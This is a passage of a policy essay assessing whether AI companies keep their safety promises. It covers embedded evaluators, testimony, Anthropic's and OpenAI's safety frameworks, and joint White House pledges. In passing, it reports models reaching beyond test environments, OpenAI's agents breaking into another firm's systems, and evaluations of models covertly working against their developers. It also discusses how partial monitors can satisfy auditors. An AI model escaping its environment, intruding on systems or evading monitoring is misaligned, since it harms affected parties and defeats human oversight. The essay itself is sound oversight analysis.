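| METR at Anthropic | Six staff assess risks, with office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
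| METR at OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward; a test of OpenAI's monitoring is to follow | One training run; a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months on whether models could covertly work against their developers | OpenAI selects the staff they can speak with and can ask for redactions |
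| Transluce at OpenAI | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Studies the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Anthropic has largely done what Amodei promised. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, it encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. It withholds the models' architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share even that when the need is serious enough. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Most of this account comes from Anthropic,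 but METR has said its report will describe the limits of its access.

What OpenAI has delivered so far is useful but falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team also works under a rule that few employees face. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports.

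The rules on publication can also limit how much of what employees say reaches readers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells the team that colleagues switched off a monitor for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo cannot access the records, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. That is better than silence, but readers still have to guess what OpenAI declined to confirm.

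In its defence, OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI's agents had also broken into another firm's systems, so it had reason to be careful about giving newcomers wide access to its own. These points would justify starting small, and OpenAI could have described the arrangement as a first step towards Altman's promise. According to Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, it instead mentioned only the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a joint pledge from late September with looser terms. He takes this as a sign that the company is retreating from what Altman said, though he hopes he is wrong. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged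 that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had outlined.

Both companies choose their own evaluators, which makes the evaluators' independence a problem. Anthropic says an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which could be taken as a sign of its independence.

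An independent evaluator cannot make a company act on what it finds. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a requirement to fix deficiencies. Both chief executives have supported requiring evaluators by law. OpenAI backed a bill in the House of Representatives that would do so, and Amodei made evaluators one of his five principles for legislation. At the start of December, though, both companies' arrangements were still voluntary. Amodei wrote only that Anthropic hoped to formalize its steps over time. His essay had called for ongoing access, but two of OpenAI's four assessors had agreed to pilots lasting weeks or months.

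### Testimony

Company leaders also testify to lawmakers, where a false statement can be a crime. In the United States, a witness who lies to a congressional committee about a material point can face up to five years in prison, and a witness under oath can also be charged with perjury. Prosecutions are rare, but Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to making false statements to Congress. UK select committees seldom put witnesses on oath, but deliberately misleading a committee can be a contempt of Parliament.

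The threat of punishment deters false statements of fact better than it deters broken promises. Altman told a Senate subcommittee under oath in May 2023 that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. He would have risked prosecution if OpenAI had already been training the model, but not if it had changed its plans in July, because he had described them truthfully in May.

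Witnesses who testify under oath can still change their opinions later. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Sam Altman proposed a government agency to license the most capable AI systems. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Lawmakers therefore get more from factual questions, such as "How much compute did the safety team receive last year?", than from asking whether a company is committed to safety.

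### What a public reversal costs

Company leaders can usually break promises they make outside testimony, such as in a post, without being fined, although consumer and securities laws cover some misleading statements. Some people conclude that informal statements are worthless. Tech Trenches describes Anthropic's voluntary delay this way, because Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume.

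The opposing view is that executives lose trust when they reverse a commitment. Staff are the most likely to penalize a reversal, because they can see what the company is doing and can work elsewhere. When Leike publicly resigned, OpenAI lost a research leader and a dispute over chips became news. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He claims those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious interest in telling this story, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates mention such a practice mainly to fit in. Still, a company that recruits on its principles risks losing staff and recruits if it drops them.

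Lawmakers can also apply pressure, and the senators' 2024 letter at least made Altman restate his promise. There is less evidence that customers or investors punish a reversal. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026 despite the dispute over the AI frontier.

The evaluator pledges suggest that informal promises can have some value, since both companies had admitted outside assessors within ten weeks. Critics could also measure the narrower programme against Altman's phrase "employee-like", and OpenAI had to answer them. The effect of the post itself is harder to judge. OpenAI was under pressure over the Hugging Face attack and had signed the White House Accord, so it might have admitted assessors anyway. A specific public promise from a chief executive probably makes some version of the promised thing more likely, but the company still decides what form it takes.

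No published survey experiment appears to have tested whether the public believes an AI company's promise more in one channel than in another, and the experiments on costly signals described earlier concern states. The closest evidence on companies comes from *Negative News and Investor Trust* (2018), in which Elliott, Grant and Hodge found that people acting as investors trusted a chief executive more when company news came from the executive's own Twitter account than when it came from the firm's investor relations account or website. If the same holds for safety promises, people may put the most trust in executives' personal accounts, which have the weakest procedures.

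Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) found in *Corporate Hypocrisy* that consumers judged a company more hypocritical when they read its statement of principles before, rather than after, learning of conduct that contradicted it. This fits the idea that promising first makes a later lapse more damaging, at least among people who remember the promise.

Researchers could easily test this directly. They could show randomly assigned groups the same promise to embed evaluators, presented to one group as a post by Altman, to another as a clause in a safety framework and to a third as a term in a contract, and ask each group how likely OpenAI was to keep it. They could then tell everyone that OpenAI had restricted the evaluators' access and measure how far trust fell in each group.

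## Published safety frameworks and how they change

In a safety framework, a company describes what it will do if a particular danger appears, whereas its leader's posts and interviews usually describe what it intends to do. The company names a threat, such as terrorists using a model to make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold for it. It then explains how it will test whether a model has reached that threshold, which safeguards it will add, and who will decide whether they are good enough.

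This conditional form suits a company that doesn't know how soon its models will become dangerous. The company takes on most of the burden only when a model crosses a threshold, and outsiders can find out in advance what the company should do then. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of the companies' texts, counted twelve frameworks by December 2025.

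### One threshold, step by step

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2 applied from May 2025 to February 2026 and had a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the wording METR quotes, a model crossed this threshold if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

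Anthropic assumed that determined attackers might steal the model or trick it into ignoring its safety training. Since that training could hide a dangerous skill, the company promised to test versions of the model without it. It also promised to run a full round of tests when a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested, or when six months of improvements had accumulated.

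Anthropic had to apply safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) unless it could make the case that a model was far enough below the threshold. The safeguards covered both theft and misuse of the model. Testers had to attack the system and show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to consistently get dangerous help from it. If the safeguards were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve temporary substitutes that gave the same assurance.

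A vague word anywhere in this chain leaves room for argument. Suppose science graduates complete 40% of the steps in a harmless practice version of the task with only the internet, and 55% with the model's help. Anthropic gave no figure for "significantly", so readers could disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the same problem with "meaningful", but it at least fixes the point of comparison as the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed date, a company could compare each model with its slightly less dangerous predecessor and never find a significant difference.

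### What the twelve frameworks share

METR found that all twelve companies describe safeguards for released models and some form of oversight, and say they intend to update their frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine state conditions for halting a release. Only eight state conditions for halting development, which matters because a thief can steal an unreleased model.

These counts make the frameworks look more alike than they are. Microsoft and NVIDIA are both among the eight. Microsoft wrote that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it "will pause development and deployment" until it can. NVIDIA referred only to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which doesn't specify when a pause would be necessary. Google DeepMind may accept the security around a dangerous model if it matches that of other models with similar capabilities, so a company with this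 clause could keep its commitment even if models across the industry were easy to steal.

A company can still loosen a commitment that sets a precise number. Magic, which builds coding models, promised that once its models scored above 50% on a public coding benchmark, it would have a full system of safety tests in place before going much further. Anyone could check that figure, but Magic also wrote that it might raise the threshold over time with its board's approval.

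### Five questions for any framework

The main things to check in a safety framework are who sets the thresholds, who judges whether a model has crossed one, who can amend the text, whether the company logs changes to the text, and what releases the company from its commitments. The table shows these details for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's framework of April 2025.

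| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds? | Anthropic, with its board approving changes | OpenAI, whose Safety Advisory Group of senior staff approves the threat models behind them |
| Who judges whether a model has crossed one? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the last word on risk assessments | The advisory group reviews the test results; the chief executive or a delegate makes all final decisions |
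| Who can amend the text? | The same two people propose changes and the board approves them | The advisory group makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leaders decide |
| Does the company log changes? | It promises to record them and to publish each new version by the day it takes effect | Version 2 contains a list of key changes |
| What releases the company? | The lack of a clear lead, or of strong evidence that all its closest rivals are careful | Confirmation that a rival has gone ahead without comparable safeguards, under several conditions |

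Under each framework, someone inside the company decides on changes. The nearest thing to an independent check is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic must consult the trust about amendments but does not need its consent. However, the trust and the board must both approve any risk report in which Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are already dangerous.

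Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

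Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops 20%. The last condition alone would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 21%. The condition about overall risk should prevent that, but OpenAI could argue that attackers would use the rival's model anyway. The clause therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's own judgement. Its best feature is the duty to announce the change, because outsiders would then know that the standard had fallen.

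### What Anthropic changed in version 3

Anthropic's earlier policy had a stricter pause commitment. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it "will pause training" of any model at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was ready. In the worst case, it would withdraw a released model or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A footnote said Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. Otherwise, its duty to pause did not depend on what other companies did. When Anthropic introduced version 2.0 in October 2024, it said it was maintaining its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

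Anthropic dropped that commitment sixteen months later, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version separates the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said it would promote the recommendations but added that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

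The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it commits to itself is largest for the most advanced systems. One threshold covers AI that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system have security roughly at level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, enough to stop most operations by the leading state hackers. For its own security, it plans to complete "moonshot" research projects. It could finish those projects and remain well below level 4 without breaking any of its commitments.

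Anthropic in effect kept its promise about the safeguards it had already built, while withdrawing it for those it had yet to build. The weapons threshold described above remains, though it now covers only chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against them.

Anthropic also began to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". One goal is for its own testers to become better at bypassing its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to find flaws in them. Anthropic can miss a goal without breaking a promise, but it would break one by hiding the miss, because it has promised to report whether it meets the goals. It also promises to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because it cannot reach it.

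Other parts of the new policy are stricter. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must also describe noteworthy departures from the practices in its previous report. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic meets these duties more easily than they could check the old promise of adequate safeguards, because anyone can see whether a report has appeared. METR has already reviewed part of the first one. But a company can candidly report that a model is dangerous and still release it.

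### When Anthropic would still delay

The policy's remaining promises to delay are in an appendix. They apply to models Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This duty ends if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong argument for their safety. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and delay until it does. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises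 a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily a delay.

Many likely situations fall between the first two cases. Suppose Anthropic and three competitors are all close to a highly capable model, and two of the three competitors are careful. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because one competitor is careless. Uncertainty about whether a competitor is careful has the same effect, because Anthropic is committed to delaying only if it has strong evidence. Under OpenAI's release clause, by contrast, safeguards stay in place until OpenAI confirms that a rival has acted without them.

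Under Zach Stein-Perlman's proposal for conditional commitments, described earlier, companies would explain how their rivals could give the necessary assurance. Anthropic calls on other developers to invest in demonstrations of their safety that outsiders can understand, but it does not say what would be enough, so a rival that wanted to bind Anthropic to a conditional commitment by behaving well would not know what to show it.

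Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. Since April 2026, it has also stated in the policy that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. The training delay it disclosed that October is some evidence that it means this. But outsiders cannot rely on a pause, because Anthropic has promised only to consider one.

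### How a definition can move a promise

Both promises to delay depend on the term "highly capable", whose meaning has changed since February. In version 3.0, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. By version 3.4, Anthropic had replaced this with two tests, and meeting either is enough. The first is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or is expected to, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

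Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, developers use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 9 times (3 × 3) a year. At double the pace, the gain would be about 81 times (9 × 9) a year.

In July, Anthropic clarified that its second test is met only if overall progress speeds up, not if AI tools merely offset a slowdown. Suppose that progress would have slowed from ninefold a year to threefold without AI tools, and that the tools brought it back up to ninefold. The tools would have doubled the pace, because two years of threefold progress also give a ninefold gain, but Anthropic would not count the test as met. It reasons that the slowdown and the boost from AI tools might continue to cancel out, and that the threshold should mark the point when AI begins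 to improve itself dramatically faster. It admits that this point has been hard to define.

The reasoning is plausible, but the definition of "highly capable" also determines when Anthropic must delay and when it must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report. By raising the bar for "highly capable", Anthropic postponed both duties. Readers of a revised framework can find such effects by searching for every clause that uses a redefined term.

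In this case a reader could at least find the change, because Anthropic logged and explained it. Its changelog lists eight revisions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some made the policy stricter. One in April 2026 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Others loosened the policy or did both. The July revision required Anthropic to disclose when it had removed material from a public report, but it also reduced the group guaranteed to see the full report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

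The log has limits. The entry for version 3.0, by far the most important, calls it a "comprehensive rewrite", and the details are on another page. A logged change can also be conveniently timed. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It first put that standard into effect later that month. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the main danger came from large numbers of people misusing the model. That may be right, but the argument would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made the change a year earlier.

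### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on every developer, so no company acting alone can achieve what all of them could together. If a careful company paused while the others carried on, it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models, and the least careful companies would set the pace of development. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused.

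Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic have defended the change on the same grounds. The company also argues that a rigid threshold puts pressure on the people who apply it. Suppose tests leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, and concluding that it has would stop the company's main project for a year. Even honest staff may then interpret the results as showing that it hasn't. They have less reason to avoid concluding that it has if the only consequence is a frank public report.

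This argument has some force, since the people who judge the tests work for the company that would have to stop. But it only partly supports the new policy. Anthropic still ties its promises to delay to the threshold for automated research, so the pressure will return where the stakes are highest. A frank finding is also less useful to the public if the company doesn't have to act on it.

A more serious objection to the collective action argument is that a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. Anthropic has now removed the promise for many of those situations. It had also anticipated careless rivals, since the footnote in its earlier policy provided for them.

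If every developer excuses its own conduct by pointing to careless rivals, each can become an excuse for the others. Anthropic also treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed in its argument, but a pause by a leading company could embarrass the others into acting or persuade a government to intervene. Nobody knows how likely that is, and Anthropic could reasonably answer that it should not risk its position on that possibility.

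The argument is a good reason not to promise to stop for as long as necessary while others continue, but it does not rule out a shorter pause. Anthropic could have promised to stop for three months if it crossed the threshold, whatever its rivals did, and to publish what it had found. That would have limited the disadvantage to Anthropic while giving governments and other developers time to respond. Given Anthropic's training delay in 2026, a pause of a few months seems conceivable.

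Anthropic changed the policy before it needed the exemption, writing in February that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". A company that wanted only to avoid embarrassment could have left the promise in place and found a reason to ignore it later. The early change gave outsiders a warning, but it also means they will never learn whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise.

### OpenAI's unwritten safeguards

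OpenAI has kept a strict rule but has been slow to write the standards the rule depends on. Its Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. At the High threshold, a model significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. At the Critical threshold, a model could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development.

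OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the April 2025 version, promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the new attention to models that might act against the company's wishes when its own staff use them. But it objected that OpenAI had generally not said how sure it must be that a safeguard works, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

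OpenAI had not yet written safeguards for the Critical level, so there were none to assess. It said it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also promised to "review and potentially update" the framework at least once a year, and expected to update it again before any of its models reached the Critical level.

The first anniversary came on 15 April 2026. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate compliance framework but said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the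 company needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. The company wrote, "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework", but gave no date.

On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra that month. The company does not appear to have published a new version of the framework before the release, or by 18 November, 19 months after version 2.

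Whether OpenAI broke its word depends on which statement one has in mind:

- The yearly review may have taken place. OpenAI did not promise to publish it, and "potentially update" allowed it to change nothing.
- The update before any model reached the Critical level was only an expectation, and it turned out to be wrong.
- The promise to halt development is the hardest to judge. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and set out stricter rules for work on Astra, including stronger isolation from the internet and monitoring whenever the model used tools. It described the safeguards it required for Critical capabilities in the same post in which it announced that Astra had them.

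OpenAI can argue that it did specify the safeguards, since it never said they had to appear in the framework itself. That reading is tenable on the public evidence, which shows no clear breach. But OpenAI in effect announced the standard together with its conclusion that Astra met it, so it lost much of the benefit of having a framework, which is that outsiders can see the standard before the company has to meet it.

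Later statements have made it harder to tell which rules apply. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review between each stage of a model's life, from research to use by staff to public release. The company also now prepares safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough. These sound like improvements, but OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, whereas the framework makes that group responsible for judging whether the safeguards are sufficient. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI has changed the group's role or worded the post loosely.

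### Is a promise worth less if the company can revise it?

Neither company hid that it could change its commitments. OpenAI called its framework a "living document" in the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and Anthropic says it always intended its policy to be one. They had good reason to allow for changes, because the science was young. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic dropped its three-month testing schedule after finding that it left teams too little time to improve the tests.

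Schelling argued that a commitment is more credible when the person making it has little discretion, which is a reason to make promises rigid. If a company promises to pause in all circumstances and then does not, everyone can see the breach. But a company that writes its own promise can also delete it, and its board could update the policy even without the words "we may update this policy."

When nobody outside the company can enforce a safety framework, an observer has to weigh how much a promise would achieve against the chance that the company will keep it. As an invented example, suppose a pause for as long as necessary would prevent 10 units of harm and a three-month pause would prevent 3. If the company has a 20% chance of keeping the first promise and an 80% chance of keeping the second, the first is worth 2 units and the second 2.4. If the chance of keeping the first promise is 30%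 instead, it is worth 3 units, which is more than the second. Supporters and critics of Anthropic's revision disagree about how likely the company was to keep its old promise. Supporters tend to think it would never have done so at a ruinous cost, while critics think there was a real chance that it would have.

A rigid promise that a company will probably drop also harms the people who rely on it. Employees may join because of it, and lawmakers may decide that they do not need to act. When the company drops it, both groups have lost time they could have used to look for other protection. A smaller promise that the company openly revises does less of this harm, provided that people read the revisions.

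On balance, Anthropic's new policy is more credible than its old one, though it promises less where the danger is greatest. OpenAI's framework is now harder to rely on than Anthropic's, even though its written rule on Critical models is stricter, because readers have to piece together the current standard from blog posts. An outsider has some reason to trust either company's description of its present safeguards, but much less reason to trust what it says it would do about a far more capable model several years from now.

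Companies could make revisable promises more credible by giving advance notice of changes. Anthropic commits to publishing a new version of its framework by the day it takes effect, so it could remove a promise on the day the promise would have applied. If it had to announce any weakening 90 days in advance, outsiders could rely on the current text for at least that long, and staff, customers and lawmakers would have time to object. Anthropic could also require the trust's consent to any change that loosens a safeguard. It could still correct its mistakes under these rules.

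## Pledges signed jointly with governments

In a joint pledge, several companies sign the same text, usually in public and at a government's request. None of them can change the wording alone, whereas each can rewrite its own safety framework whenever its leaders agree to. Outsiders can hold every signatory to one list of promises instead of comparing a dozen differently worded frameworks. The government that witnessed the signing can complain if a company falls short.

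Each signatory also gets some assurance about its rivals. A company that fears losing sales to a careless competitor has less to worry about if the competitor has promised to take the same precautions. After six companies signed a pledge at the White House in September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta welcomed the commitment from the leaders of "every major American lab" in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

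That assurance depends on evidence that rivals keep their word, which joint pledges seldom provide for. They usually have no inspector or penalty, and many have no deadline. The government may also lose interest or leave office. In 2023 the Biden White House said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but its term ended eighteen months later. The next administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the companies' pledge in place.

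### What the companies promised

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* are a list of eight. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The list covers:

- red-teaming, which means attacking one's own model to find dangerous behaviour
- sharing information about risks
- protecting model weights from theft
- rewarding outsiders who report flaws
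- marking AI-generated images and sound
- publishing reports on new models
- research on risks to society
- using AI on problems such as climate change

Some of these promises are much firmer than others. The companies "commit to publish reports" on significant new models, but only to "work toward" sharing information, and they "commit generally" to protecting children.

The White House also changed the scope between the two signings. In July, promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than the industry's best, so a company that trailed its competitors could keep releasing models without having to report on any of them. In September, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model, so the promises could also apply to companies that trailed. The companies intended the pledge to last until regulations on substantially the same issues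 came into force, but they didn't specify whose regulations. A signatory could therefore argue that a state or European law had already ended it.

The second pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, dates from the Seoul summit of May 2024. The UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, announced that 16 companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, would "not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". This is the strongest promise in the three pledges because it covers development as well as release. But Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that the signatories would set the thresholds for unacceptable risk, so each company decides for itself what "sufficiently" means.

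The Seoul pledge also had a deadline. According to the Longterm Wiki, 20 organisations eventually signed, and each had to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France in February 2025. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. If its count was complete, at least eight signatories still hadn't published one ten months after the deadline. The deadline probably led others to publish sooner, since xAI dated the first draft of its framework 10 February 2025.

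The third pledge is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of 29 September 2026, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It followed a run of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The text, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

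1. "Robust internal controls" to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as they should, and to ensure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

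The second and third layers test whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company sets up a monitor to check 1% of what its models do, and the monitor reliably checks that 1%, an auditor could truthfully report that the control operates as intended, although nobody is checking the other 99%. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditor's findings.

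### Scoring the 2023 pledge

The most thorough evidence on whether companies keep joint pledges comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The study splits the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator and gave a source for each score. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people scoring at random, with the study's final pass rate, would have agreed about half the time, so the scoring involved a good deal of judgement.

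Wang and colleagues accepted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A zero therefore means they found no adequate public evidence, and a company that did the work without saying so gets the same score as one that did nothing. The researchers acknowledge this, and note that only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything.

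The average score was 53%. The table groups the companies by when they signed. For Palantir and Scale AI, it uses the scores from the study's detailed score sheet, because the lower figures in the text are inconsistent with the averages.

| Signed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
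| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The first group's higher scores may not mean that the keenest signatories are the most reliable. Six of its seven companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The exception, Inflection, scored no better than the weakest companies in the second group. Company size or Forum membership may therefore explain the gap as well as early signing does. Membership also earned points directly, since it counted towards two indicators on information sharing. These are worth 7 percentage points, compared with a gap of 34 between members and everyone else. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date.

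The scores also can't show that the pledge changed anything, because nobody had scored the companies before they signed. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

The averages by commitment vary even more, and some of them mislead without a look at the indicators behind them.

| Commitment | Average | Behind the average |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and sound | 92% | Half the companies passed by default because their main models make neither; the other half averaged about 84% |
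| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 report what their models can do, but only 5 report tests for severe dangers |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 12 do safety research; 2 show that they empower the teams that deal with misuse |
| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 joined a consortium run by a US government institute; 2 give the government non-public information |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 2 cover every risk named in the pledge |
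| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | None met the study's standard for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 8 have some kind of reward scheme for flaws in their AI |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 10 score zero |

### One indicator from wording to score

In the pledge, the companies promise "a robust insider threat detection program" that matches the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. Wang and colleagues score this promise by whether a company runs an insider threat detection programme for its models or AI services. Their criterion leaves out both "robust" and the comparison with trade secrets, so a feeble programme would pass.

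Anthropic passed because it mentioned an insider risk programme in its safety framework. Amazon failed because the team found nothing specific to its Nova models. Nvidia sells tools of this kind to customers but failed because it had not clearly said that it uses them itself. OpenAI also failed. Its entry in the score sheet cites a 2024 article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", which suggests that OpenAI was at least building a programme, but the study did not count press reports.

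Palantir received the only other pass, by default, because the team did not regard it as a developer of frontier models. It got two more default passes for the security of model weights. Those two passes appear to explain why the study gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another.

Only one company in 16 showed publicly that it had kept this promise. The true number is probably higher, since companies have good reason not to reveal how they catch spies. They have less excuse for silence on public reporting, because they promised to publish. Only five companies reported tests for severe dangers, and only five reported the results of adversarial testing. Those figures are better evidence of broken promises than the lower average for security, though a company could still reply that the pledge didn't cover the model in question.

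When a company has said nothing publicly, another option is to ask it directly. Wang and colleagues report that Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review questioned the first seven signatories in 2024 and that six answered. She found clear progress on red-teaming and watermarking, and less on information sharing and reporting. Her findings broadly agree with the scores, although her evidence also came largely from the companies.

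### Are vague promises kept less often?

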